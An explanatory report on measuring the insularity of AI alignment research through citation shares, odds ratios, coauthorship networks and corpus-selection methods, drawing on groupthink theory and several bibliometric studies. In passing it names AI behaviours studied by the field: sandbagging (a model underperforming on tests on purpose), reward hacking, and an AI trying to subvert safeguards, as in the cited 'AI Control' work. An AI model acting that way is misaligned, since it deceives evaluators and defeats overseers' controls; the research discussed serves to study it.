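# Measuring the Insularity of AI Alignment Research with Citations, Coauthorship and Venues

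## What insularity is and how it bears on groupthink

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. AI companies and small non-profit organisations do much of the work, and university groups do a growing part of it. Critics, including some in the field, say that alignment researchers form a closed circle whose members read and work with one another and depend on the same donors. The structural part of this complaint is about insularity, the degree to which a research community cites, works with and publishes among its own members more than expected for its size. The other part is about groupthink, a psychologist's term for a group that values agreement above judgement. Analysts can measure insularity, at least roughly, but groupthink is a claim about how people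 reason together, and the theory linking it to closed groups has a mixed record.

### The charge and the ethnography

*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes a field with its own training programmes, donors and places to publish. Some alignment researchers post their findings first, or only, on the web forum LessWrong. A more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people whom existing members trust, and a job in alignment is not enough to get in. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. The best known, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024 (it is also Transformer's main funder). The article warns of "an intellectual bubble where groupthink may be mistaken for truth".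 As a concrete example of the harm insularity does, it reports a complaint from specialists in natural language processing, the established study of how computers handle text. They say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts, skip the mainstream venues and then reinvent existing methods. If so, we would expect the newcomers' reference lists to omit relevant older work.

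An earlier version of the charge concerned who the members are. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement, centred on Oxford and Silicon Valley, that had come to drive the research agenda in AI.

Alignment researchers have practical reasons for avoiding academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is far too long for such a fast-moving field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him other reasons for not publishing at machine learning venues: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and nobody wanted to. But Krueger also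 says that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. A community may be closed because it shut others out or because others stayed away, and citation counts cannot distinguish the two.

The fullest outside study of the community is an ethnography, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues began at Princeton in 2022 and published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) have merged into an epistemic community, meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They say it sustains itself at four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Their introduction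 describes a typical path, in which a student joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends spare time on safety papers from the community's forums.

Ahmed added detail in interviews. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said that many members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, that they shared a small canon of books, and that they posted research without peer review, which others quickly built on. Most of the people she interviewed struck her as earnest, and not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. When Hendrix asked about insularity in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed recalled a "tightly clustered community" but was more interested in how outsiders came to it. She said some were computer science professors who accepted a grant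 to get out of a semester's teaching and did not ask what project the money supported.

None of this gives a numerical measure of insularity. Ahmed and colleagues aimed at a "rich analytical description" of one community and chose not to explore parallel ones in depth, so they could not say whether AI safety is more closed than other specialities. A description of this kind also cannot establish what share of the members' citations or collaborations stays inside the community. The sampling is another problem. Ahmed says that the team started its search for safety researchers from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, and a search that begins with one donor will tend to find people who know each other. The study also found members spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so a simple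 tally of employers would make the same community look open.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), by contrast, reports disagreement within the field. Its author interviewed 17 AI safety experts, many of whom held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But opposition to such views was stronger than the author had expected, and the field seemed more split than an outsider might infer. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common dissent is, but they are evidence against unanimity. A field whose members disagree can still be insular, since they may cite only each other.

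### Janis's model

William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, and the Yale psychologist Irving Janis developed it into a theory in books published in 1972 and 1982, as Montgomery College's *Chapter 13* recounts. Janis studied American policy fiascos, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, and compared them with two decisions he thought had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that in the fiascos, group members' desire for unanimity had overridden their motivation to weigh the alternatives realistically.

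Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, lay out the model as a causal chain that starts from three sets of conditions:

- **Cohesion.** The members form a close in-group. Janis held that groupthink requires moderate to high cohesion, but that cohesion alone does not produce it.
- **Structural faults.** The group is insulated from outsiders. It has no tradition of impartial leadership and no norms that require methodical procedures. Its members resemble each other in social background and ideology.
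- **A stressful situation.** The group faces an outside threat and sees little hope of a better solution than its leader's. Recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma may also have lowered its self-esteem.

Under these conditions, according to Janis, members start to seek agreement for its own sake. Eight symptoms follow, including self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, an illusion of invulnerability, and self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group. The group then searches poorly for information, ignores the risks of its preferred option and draws up no contingency plans, which makes a good outcome less likely.

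Critics of alignment research understandably apply Janis's model of groupthink to it, since the researchers share a mission, some believe they have only a few years to achieve it, and many live close together. But this resemblance is weak evidence of groupthink, because Janis built his theory from cases whose outcomes he already knew.

### Did cohesion or structure predict groupthink?

Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, tested the model on ten cases, seven that Janis had analysed and three more that he had suggested. According to Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, the team used a Q sort, in which a rater ranks a fixed set of statements from the most to the least characteristic of a group. They ranked the statements for each case from the viewpoint of authors who had written about it, then compared the rankings with those expected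 for a perfect example of groupthink and for careful, "vigilant" decision-making. The results matched Janis's own division of his seven cases into five of groupthink and two of vigilance. Of the three additional cases, Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany also matched groupthink, but the American operations to rescue the crew of the ship Mayaguez and the hostages in Iran did not.

The team then used LISREL, a statistical program for models in which one variable affects the next, to estimate each link in the chain. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, which was strongly linked through the symptoms to defective decisions. Cohesion and the stressful situation were only weakly linked to agreement-seeking, and Tetlock's team suggested a simpler model that leaves both out.

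This is convenient for anyone who works with publication data, which can show something of a community's structure but very little of its team spirit. The evidence is still thin, because ten episodes are few for a causal model and most people who write about a famous decision know how it ended. The analysis also grouped the structural faults together, so it cannot show the effect of insulation alone.

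Clark McCauley's 1989 reanalysis, which Esser also summarises, examined the conditions separately. The best predictors of groupthink were insulation, leaders who promoted their own option, and homogeneity. But McCauley had only eight decisions to analyse, and the same advisers made two of them during the Cuban missile crisis. They first settled quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink, and then carefully considered what form it should take. The group's structure can hardly have changed much in between, which suggests that structure alone does not determine whether groupthink occurs. Neck and Moorhead's (1992) study of the DeLorean trial supports this. They found five of Janis's conditions but no groupthink, which they attributed mainly to methodical procedures.

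Laboratory evidence is thin, and it does not support cohesion as a cause of groupthink. Aldag and Fuller describe a 1977 experiment in which Flowers gave student teams a school personnel problem. Teams whose leaders pressed for their own decision proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but prior acquaintance among the students did not have the effect Janis would have predicted. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, concluded that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. Nearly all of this work concerns small groups with a decision to make, so it applies only by analogy to a research field, which has no chair and no single decision. Evidence from other sciences on whether closed communities err more is more directly relevant.

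### What publication records contain

A scholarly paper lists the earlier works it draws on. If a 2026 paper lists a 2023 paper, the newer paper makes a reference and the older one receives a citation. Databases combine these lists, so an analyst can trace which works a community references and who cites that community.

Coauthorship can also be drawn as a network in which each researcher is a point and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana and Chloe are two steps apart, connected only through Ben. A closed community would appear as a group of points with many lines among them and few leading out.

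Finally, records show where work appeared. The main outlets in machine learning are peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Researchers usually also post a preprint, a version of the paper that they put online before or without peer review, most often in the repository arXiv. Grey literature means forum posts, laboratory web pages and reports that have not passed through a journal or conference. Citation databases generally cover grey literature badly, which is a serious gap for a field that has much of its discussion on forums.

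### Which structural faults leave a trace

Insulation leaves the clearest trace in publication records. Researchers who ignore outsiders will rarely cite them, write with them or submit papers to their conferences, and an analyst can count all of these. The counts are imperfect evidence of insulation, because authors sometimes cite work only to dismiss it and sometimes know work well without citing it.

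Publication records show only some kinds of homogeneity. Affiliations give a researcher's institution and country, and earlier papers give a fair idea of their discipline, so an analyst could check Ahmed's remark about the subjects that members had studied. Janis also meant similarity in social background and ideology, which are harder to measure. Names are a poor guide to social background, and databases don't record beliefs such as whether an author expects AI to cause human extinction.

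In Janis's model, the leader states a preference and the others adopt it. This happens in meetings, so bibliographies hardly capture it. The nearest counterpart in a research field may be a dominant company or donor. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability on the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Papers often name their funders in the acknowledgements, but this does not show whether the money influenced the choice of topic.

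Procedure is almost as hard to observe. Referees have reviewed a conference paper, but learning more about how the work was done requires reading it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, did this for a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to provoke failures) of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. With so few papers, the true rate of independent verification could be as high as 28 percent, and only one person coded them. The measure also misses most replications, since these normally come out after the paper they test. Without a matching sample of mainstream papers, we can't tell whether alignment research does worse. The difficulty of observing procedure matters because Neck and Moorhead thought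 methodical procedure had prevented groupthink in the DeLorean trial.

### Why a percentage needs a comparison

The simplest measure of insulation is the in-group citation share, the fraction of a community's references that go to its own papers. This share is meaningful only when compared with the community's share of all the papers available to cite. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 machine learning papers, 600 are about computer vision and 50 are about alignment. Vision papers give 60 percent of their references to vision papers, and alignment papers give 30 percent of theirs to alignment papers. Vision's in-group share is twice as high, but it is exactly what would result from choosing references at random. Random choice would give alignment papers only 5 percent of references, so alignment papers cite their own field six times as often as chance predicts.

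Chance also matters when numbers are small. If authors each drew 20 references at random from this pool, they would pick one alignment paper on average, but about one author in 13 would pick three or more. Three in-group references in a single paper are therefore not evidence of insularity, but the same 15 percent across thousands of references would be very hard to attribute to chance.

Researchers cite work on their own topic, so nearly every speciality will exceed the blind rate, and a sixfold excess might be ordinary for a small one. It would be fairer to compare alignment with another speciality of similar size and age, or with a null model, a randomised version of the data that keeps some of its features fixed. The excess also depends on the size of the pool. If the analyst had started from 10,000 papers, with the same 50 on alignment, blind picking would find an alignment paper 0.5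 percent of the time, and the excess would be sixtyfold even though the references were the same.

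## Deciding which papers count as alignment research

Real papers don't come labelled as alignment research, as the 50 in that example did. AI safety has no authoritative journal, and the main repositories have no category for it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore wrote its own definition when it set out to count the field. Other analysts have defined the field differently, and their corpora, the sets of papers they treat as the field, range from 383 papers to more than 50,000. These corpora include AI safety in general, sometimes with AI ethics added, so none of them covers alignment alone.

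### Ways to draw the boundary

The most direct way is to pick the papers by hand, from a reading list or from the output of people known to do the work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) built most of its safety corpus this way. It reused the 383 papers from an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), and added 1,397 from a list of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. The list included Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but also RAND and Meta. Checking papers by hand keeps out most of the irrelevant ones. But the corpus can only contain work by people the list-makers had heard of, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their selection may be biased.

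Keyword searches can find the others. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) ran an early keyword survey of publications from 1985 to 2019. They wrote a query for each topic, tried it in Scopus, a large commercial index, and reworded it until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant. Then they ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. They dropped some topics, such as verifiability, because no wording kept out enough irrelevant results.

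Tuning of this sort controls how many irrelevant papers a query returns, but it doesn't recover the relevant papers the query misses. The query for value alignment, for example, required "ethics", "artificial", and either "value alignment" or "alignment problem", so it could easily miss a purely technical paper on learning human preferences. Other queries were broad, and the technical journals with the most hits were *Expert Systems with Applications* and *IEEE Access*, which are not obvious places to look for alignment research.

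A language model can judge a paper by its subject instead of its vocabulary. The analyst gives the model a definition of alignment research and a paper's title and abstract, then asks for a yes or no. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used this as a second filter after keywords. *S2ORC Safety*, a public dataset by matthewkenney, relies on it more heavily. GPT-5.4 mini selected the dataset's 16,806 computer science papers in two rounds, first screening groups of papers with similar text and then labelling individual papers. A further pass reconsidered exclusions that looked suspicious.

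Trained classifiers learn the boundary from examples. For ETO's classifier, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the team then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them text patterns, used these to put provisional labels on thousands of articles, and trained a statistical model on the result. In testing, 73.1 percent of the articles that the model flagged were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8 percent of the articles about safety (its recall). The staff's own judgement limits how accurate the model can be. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the labels agreed only 75 percent of the time.

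The classifier's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out when counting papers. If the same rates held for 30,000 flagged articles, about 21,900 would be genuine and the classifier would have missed another 5,600, for a true total of about 27,500. But the roughly 8,000 wrongly flagged papers would matter a good deal in a study of who cites whom.

In citation clustering, an algorithm first groups papers that have many citation links with one another, without using their text. An analyst then decides which groups are about safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* used clusters from ETO's Map of Science to identify prominent safety topics such as data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

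The same article gave ETO's first count, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gave the next. The table lists both counts with the other corpora.

| Study | Rule | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) | Keyword search plus 11 seed papers, then screening by hand | Up to November 2023 | 383 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) | The 383 above, plus papers from listed laboratories and researchers | Up to July 2025 | 1,780 |
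| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, then a language model, at 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | 6,442, about half of them on ethics |
| Juric and colleagues | One tuned keyword query per topic | 1985–2019 | No total given |
| ETO, first count | Trained classifier | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 |
| ETO, second count | Trained classifier | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 |
| ETO, current almanac | Trained classifier | 2019–2024 | Roughly 56,000 |

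The last figure is an estimate. ETO credits American organisations with 11,829 safety articles and a 21 percent share, which implies a total of about 56,000. The ETO rows do not reliably show growth. The second count gave American organisations 30 percent of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The current count gives them fewer, even though it covers 2024 instead of 2018 and American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. Changes in the data probably explain the drop. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says that ETO had removed Web of Science records from its corpus, and *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that ETO had revised its information on authors' employers.

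### One filter from start to finish

To measure how separate researchers in AI safety and AI ethics are, Roytburg and Miller collected all 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, except for the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet in the official proceedings. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or security. They left out arXiv preprints, partly because these have not passed peer review and often duplicate conference papers. They also thought the only feasible way to find the relevant preprints was to follow links between papers, which would have built the network they wanted to measure into the data.

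Next they drew up lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields. The safety list includes both specialised terms, such as "corrigibility" (an AI system's tendency to accept correction), and common words, such as "testing" and "validation". They kept every paper that matched at least one keyword, which left 11,831 papers.

The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified the remaining papers in batches of eight. Its instructions were to accept a paper only if its main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics, and to reject applications of AI to other fields, ordinary cybersecurity, and datasets or surveys that added nothing new to either field. It accepted 6,442 papers.

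Finally, Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper that matched "red teaming", "jailbreaking" and "hate speech" would score two thirds. They counted papers with a score of 1 as pure safety (2,874 papers), those with 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and everything in between as mixed (609). A single keyword from the other list can therefore move a paper out of a pure group. The choice of keywords also determines how some debatable papers are classified. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one, so a paper on explaining loan decisions could count as pure safety if it used "explainability" and no ethics keywords.

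To test the keywords, Roytburg and Miller labelled 225 papers by hand: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated ones from NeurIPS. The safety keywords caught 90.67 percent of the safety papers but wrongly passed 41.3 percent of the others. The ethics keywords caught 80 percent of the ethics papers and wrongly passed 56 percent of the others. At these rates, a search for a rare subject would return mostly irrelevant papers. If 50 papers in every 1,000 were about safety, the safety keywords would pass 45 of them along with 392 others, so only about a tenth of the resulting corpus would be about safety. This is why they added the language model.

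These rates are not very reliable. The relevant test papers came from the surveys that supplied the keywords, so the keywords were likely to match them. The false alarms are also hard to reconcile with the main run, in which the two lists together selected only 1,970 of 15,407 NeurIPS papers, or 12.8 percent. The test may have also counted ethics papers that matched a safety keyword as false alarms, and the reverse, but this probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. It would require nearly every safety paper in the test to match an ethics keyword, whereas only 609 of the 3,483 papers with a safety keyword in the final corpus also had an ethics keyword.

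The language model did better in a separate test of 120 decisions from three conferences. Two annotators agreed with each other on 111 of them; one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. (Roytburg and Miller report the first figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is just 111 divided by 120, without kappa's correction for chance agreement.) All 120 papers had already passed the keyword filter, so the test doesn't cover papers the filter excluded.

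Although NeurIPS and ICLR are similar conferences, the model rejected almost half of the papers that the keywords had passed at NeurIPS, but only 11 of 613 at ICLR. After both filters, safety and ethics papers made up 6.7 percent of NeurIPS and 5.7 percent of ICLR, so the model seems to have evened out a difference that the keywords had produced.

### What a broad definition brings in

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined an AI term with some form of "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word for a stage in a system's life cycle, such as "design" or "deploy". This gave 2,666 papers. They added 117 by snowballing, starting from 11 influential papers and following citations to others. After screening the abstracts and reading the remaining papers in full, they kept 383. A paper had to be about AI, give the need for safe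 AI as part of its motivation, and offer something beyond a single application.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's corpus looks little like the field that critics call insular, and measuring its citations would mostly show the habits of robustness researchers. When they mapped which terms occur together, they found four groups: people and society, with terms like trust and accountability; safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error but must respect constraints; supervised learning, mostly about staying accurate when data are noisy; and adversarial attacks, in which someone designs inputs to fool a model. They also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest was noise and outliers, and the smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes corrigibility and agents that can modify their own code.

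The search accounts for some of this. The word "robust" brings in many statistics papers, and the indexes leave out most preprints and all forum posts, where much alignment research appears. Still, these researchers did say that they wanted AI to be safe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out such researchers. If they are right, the charge of insularity depends partly on the definition, because an analyst who counts only researchers worried about existential risk has already removed many of those with other connections.

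ETO's definition is also broad and includes explainability, robustness and unwanted bias. But it normally leaves out research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify, so it could miss some founding texts. Roytburg and Miller trace technical AI safety to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which they describe as setting out an agenda of five problems. On a strict reading, ETO's rule would exclude that paper, so a broad corpus can lack papers that a narrow one would contain.

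### When the selection makes a field look closed

Some rules for selecting papers would make an open field look closed. If every author in the earlier pool of 10,000 papers, 50 of them on alignment, picks 20 references at random, alignment papers receive 0.5 percent of references. If the analyst then builds the corpus through citation links, admitting only papers that cite at least one of the 50, fewer than one paper in ten qualifies. Those papers give an average of 5.2 percent of their references to alignment, about ten times the rate for the whole pool, even though every author chose at random.

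Snowballing carries this risk, though it supplied only about 4 percent of the papers screened for *AI Safety for Everyone*. Citation clusters carry more of it, because the algorithm groups papers with many links to each other and sets the boundaries where links are sparse. Finding that papers in a cluster mostly cite each other is therefore not evidence that the field is insular.

Insiders' lists have a similar effect because they select papers by who wrote them. Colleagues at one laboratory write papers together and build on each other's work, so a corpus assembled from laboratories will contain many such links. It will leave out a professor who studies reward hacking (systems that exploit flaws in how they are scored) with two students but is on nobody's list. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a list because they knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, whereas for AI ethics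 they could take all the papers from two conferences. This difference probably does limited harm to their comparison of the two fields' topics. But someone who reused their dataset to compare how closed the fields are would be comparing papers chosen largely by affiliation with papers chosen by venue.

Selecting papers by keyword can cause a milder version of the problem. An author who writes "corrigibility" or "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by a model on a test) has probably read, and will probably cite, other papers that use the word. A keyword search may miss researchers who study the same thing under an older name, which matters because language-processing specialists complain that newcomers reinvent their methods.

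Errors in a broad corpus usually make alignment research look less insular than it is. Suppose 30 percent of the references in alignment papers are to other alignment papers, but the corpus contains only 79.8 percent of those papers, which was the recall of ETO's classifier. If authors cite the missing papers as often as the rest, only about 24 percent of references will be counted as in-group. Irrelevant papers included by mistake will mostly cite work outside the corpus, which lowers the figure further.

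### What the databases leave out

Large scholarly databases contain papers but leave out most forum posts. ETO's corpus merges records from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, arXiv and two other sources, and ETO counts only works in journals, preprint repositories and similar venues as articles. Its citation data link articles to other articles in the same sources, so they omit references to LessWrong posts. If a paper cites four alignment papers, five alignment posts and 11 mainstream papers, its true in-group share is nine out of 20, or 45 percent, but a database that drops the posts will show four out of 15, or 27 percent.

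Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting safety work appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments. They also noted that MIRI had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly addressed this problem by collecting papers by hand from laboratories' websites, but they excluded blog posts, which usually lack the records a bibliographic analysis needs.

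Paper records can also have gaps. DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, does not supply abstracts, so Roytburg and Miller looked them up in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview, but still lacked abstracts for 801 NeurIPS papers. Across all subjects, ETO has no author for 21 percent of its articles and no venue for 25 percent. If its sources give several venues for one paper, it keeps the name that comes last alphabetically, which could affect comparisons of where communities publish.

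Matching authors by name can split one person into two or merge two people into one. For example, the 2025 review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh lists Balint Gyevnar of the University of Edinburgh, while their 2026 review lists Bálint Gyevnár of Carnegie Mellon. A program that compared exact spellings and employers would treat these as two people, and would not count a citation from the later review to the earlier one as Gyevnár citing himself. ETO tries to avoid such errors by stripping some special characters from names and using identifier codes where they exist.

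Splitting one researcher into several records hides self-citations and breaks links between coauthors. It can also remove people from the data. Roytburg and Miller kept only authors with at least two papers for their network, 4,564 out of 20,690, so a researcher whose two papers were listed under different spellings of their name would be dropped. Merging two researchers who share a name is just as harmful, because the combined record can appear to connect groups that have never worked together.

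Filtering papers by a single arXiv category can exclude a whole part of the field. *AI Safety Landscape*, a mapping project by moiri-gamboni, started with 712,724 computer science papers on arXiv and kept only the 112,313 in cs.AI, the category for artificial intelligence. The developer later called this "a major mistake", because authors file many safety papers under cs.LG, for machine learning. *AI Control*, on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert the safeguards, is classified only there. The finished map had no cluster on existential risk or formal verification, and about half of the papers belonged to no cluster. Losing the papers filed under machine learning could especially distort a study of insularity, since they may well be the ones closest to the mainstream.

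The same project has two less obvious errors. A language model rated each cluster's relevance to AI safety based on ten of its papers, and it gave 0.8 out of 1 to a cluster on diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms. The code for fetching citation counts also records a zero when the citation database returns an empty or unreadable response, so an analyst could mistake a paper missing from the database for one that nobody has cited.

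### Checking a corpus

The basic check is to label a sample of papers by hand, including some that the filter rejected. Roytburg and Miller's keywords rejected 90,498 papers. If 1 percent of those were about safety or ethics, some 900 papers would be missing, equal to 14 percent of the final corpus. If a random sample of 300 rejected papers contained no relevant ones, the rate would be below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, so about 900 relevant papers could still be missing. At least two people should label each paper without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree as often as ETO's annotators did, the definition should be revised before anyone tunes the filter.

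It also helps to run the analysis twice, with a narrow corpus and a broad one. Christian Schoeberl, Autumn Toney and James Dunham concluded in a 2023 report for CSET that how a study selects AI papers affects its findings, and the boundaries of AI safety are at least as vague as those of AI. A broad corpus is easy to get because ETO has released its safety labels for use with OpenAlex, as its *Documentation* for the release explains. A narrow corpus takes more work, because ideally readers would pick alignment papers out of a random sample of machine learning papers, with the authors' names and the reference lists hidden.

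If both corpora show far more in-group citation than their size predicts, the choice of boundary is unlikely to be the cause. If only the narrow corpus does, there may be a closed core inside a more open field. If the excess appears with an insiders' list but disappears when readers select the papers blind, the list is the more likely cause.

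## Measuring citation flows between alignment and mainstream machine learning

Once analysts have settled on a corpus, they can trace both the work that alignment papers cite and the work that cites alignment papers. Critics who call the field insular usually mean that alignment researchers ignore relevant outside work, which is a claim about what alignment papers cite. But a field can also be isolated because outsiders ignore it, and either pattern can change without the other.

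### Outgoing and incoming citations

Imagine a pool of 10,000 papers with 30 references each. Alignment accounts for 200 of the papers, or 2 percent, and mainstream machine learning for the rest. The references might divide as follows:

| | To alignment papers | To mainstream papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From alignment papers | 2,400 | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| From mainstream papers | 2,940 | 291,060 | 294,000 |

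The first row counts the references in alignment papers. Of these 6,000 references, 2,400 are to other alignment papers, an in-group citation share of 40 percent.

The first column counts citations to alignment papers. There are 5,340, and 55 percent of them come from mainstream papers. This share is high only because there are 49 mainstream papers for every alignment paper. Alignment papers make up 2 percent of the pool but receive only 1 percent of mainstream references, so mainstream authors cite them half as often as expected by chance.

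If mainstream authors gave alignment 0.1 percent of their references instead, the share of its incoming citations from outside the field would drop from 55 to 11 percent, even if alignment authors did nothing differently. So a finding that alignment papers get most of their citations from one another is weak evidence about what alignment researchers read.

### Correcting for size

The 40 percent in the first row needs a correction for the size of the field, which an odds ratio provides. The analyst first divides the number of in-group references by the number of outside ones to get the odds of an in-group reference. Here the odds are 2,400 to 3,600, or 0.67. The analyst then divides this by the odds that random choice would produce, which are 200 to 9,800, or about 0.02. The result is about 33, which means that an alignment author is 33 times as likely to pick any particular alignment paper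 as any particular mainstream one.

Now suppose alignment grows to 10 percent of the pool and its authors keep the same preference. Random choice would now give odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 33 gives 3.6 in-group references for each outside one, or an in-group share of about 78 percent. A typical author who used to cite 18 outside papers now cites six or seven, so growth alone has made the field look as if it had closed itself off.

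A simpler correction, dividing the in-group share by the field's share of papers, errs in the opposite direction. It gives 20 before the growth (40 divided by 2) and just under 8 afterwards (78 divided by 10), which wrongly suggests that the researchers became less insular. The odds ratio is 33 both times. The in-group share rose because alignment's share of the literature grew, not because the number of alignment papers did, so if mainstream machine learning had grown just as fast, the in-group share would have stayed at 40 percent.

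The odds ratio also needs a separate pool of citable papers for each year, because authors can only cite papers that already exist. If alignment made up 1 percent of the literature in 2021 and 3 percent in 2024, using the average for both years would make the 2024 authors look more insular than they are and the 2021 authors less insular.

Some alignment papers may be hard to find or of little use to anyone, but counting papers treats them all as equally easy to cite. One way around this is to compare alignment authors with mainstream authors. In the table, the odds that a reference goes to alignment are 0.67 for alignment authors and 0.01 for mainstream authors, so the odds ratio is 66. This second ratio measures how separate the two literatures are, but not which group is responsible for the separation. It would double if mainstream authors halved their odds of citing alignment, or if alignment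 authors doubled theirs.

### Relative prominence and field diversity

Dividing references into alignment and everything else doesn't show where the outside references go. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that do in *We are Who We Cite*, a study of natural language processing (NLP).

The first measure is relative citational prominence. For outgoing citations, it is the percentage of NLP's references that go to a field minus the average percentage that go to it across all fields. Psychology, for example, gets 2.6 percent of NLP's references, which makes it the third most cited field outside computer science. Its score is nevertheless −5.0 percentage points, because psychology gets about 7.6 percent of the average field's references. Linguistics gets 7.6 percent of NLP's references and scores +6.3, because most fields hardly cite it. The incoming version measures whether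 a field cites NLP more than the average field does.

This measure would help with alignment because its baseline is how other researchers cite, rather than chance. But it is a difference between percentages, so it suits large fields better than small ones. If alignment received 0.2 percent of the references from the average machine learning speciality and 1 percent of those from robotics, robotics would score only +0.8 points despite citing alignment at five times the average rate.

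The second measure is the Citation Field Diversity Index. The analyst squares each field's share of the references, adds up the squares and subtracts the total from 1:

Index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The index equals the chance that two references, each drawn at random from the whole set, go to different fields. If all the references go to one field, it is 0. An even split between two fields gives 0.5, and an even split among the 23 fields that Wahle and colleagues used gives 0.96. They calculate an incoming index in the same way from the fields that cite NLP.

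A low diversity index can mean that a field mostly cites itself or that it mostly cites one neighbouring field, so the index is only useful alongside the in-group share. A group of alignment researchers who give 10 percent of their references to alignment and 90 percent to mainstream machine learning would score only 0.18. A second group that gives 40 percent to alignment, 30 percent to mainstream machine learning, 20 percent to NLP and 10 percent to philosophy would score 0.70, even though it cites alignment work four times as much.

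### Natural language processing as a template

Wahle and colleagues matched 76,745 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, to Semantic Scholar, a database from which they obtained 209 million papers in all. They counted 3.1 million outgoing citations and 1.8 million incoming ones. All 23 fields had fewer incoming than outgoing citations, so the gap does not show that outsiders neglect NLP.

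The paper's headline result is a fall in the diversity index from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but the headline doesn't specify whether this is the index for incoming or outgoing citations. In the body, 0.31 is where the incoming index ended after a steep fall in the 2010s. The outgoing index fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, which the paper describes as about 30 percent, so it should have ended near 0.42.

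That level is hard to reconcile with their finding that computer science received 83 percent of NLP's references in 2020, up from about 54 percent in 1990. If one field receives 83 percent, the index can't be higher than 1 − 0.83², or 0.31, however the remaining references are spread. The trend towards computer science seems solid, but the shares show its size more reliably than the index does.

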